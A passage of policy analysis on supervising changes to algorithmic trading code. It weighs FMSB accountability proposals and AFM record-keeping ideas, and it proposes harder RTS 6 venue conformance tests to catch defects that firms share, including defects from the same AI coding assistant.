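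The weak point is that staff must judge which changes need a thorough review. If 5% of 9,000 changes a year are material and staff misclassify one in ten of those, 45 material changes would reach the market each year without proper tests. At the same rates, a firm that makes a third as many changes would release 15. Naming an accountable manager doesn't reduce that number unless the manager can slow releases down. Accountability would work if the manager used that power, and the FMSB's case depends on firms allowing it.

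The AFM's position is stronger on defects that firms share. Twenty firms can each fully comply with RTS 6 and still release code with the same misreading of an exchange's manual. The AFM's ideas for self-learning models include keeping a history of model versions and human interventions, and a similar record for code would let regulators see which firms relied on the same assistant. However, no public case shows AI-written code disturbing a regulated market, and safeguards designed for models that learn would do little to stop a router from sending its second order too early.

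An existing rule could cover part of this gap. RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm against the trading venue's system before deploying or materially updating it, to check that it works properly with the venue's matching logic and data. The FCA heard that these conformance tests differ significantly between venues, and that some firms run many more than the venue requires. An exchange could make its tests harder by including the cases that programs tend to get wrong, such as a trade that arrives after a request to cancel. Every member's router would then be tested on the same cases before it traded, so firms with the same faulty code would all fail in the test rather than in live trading.
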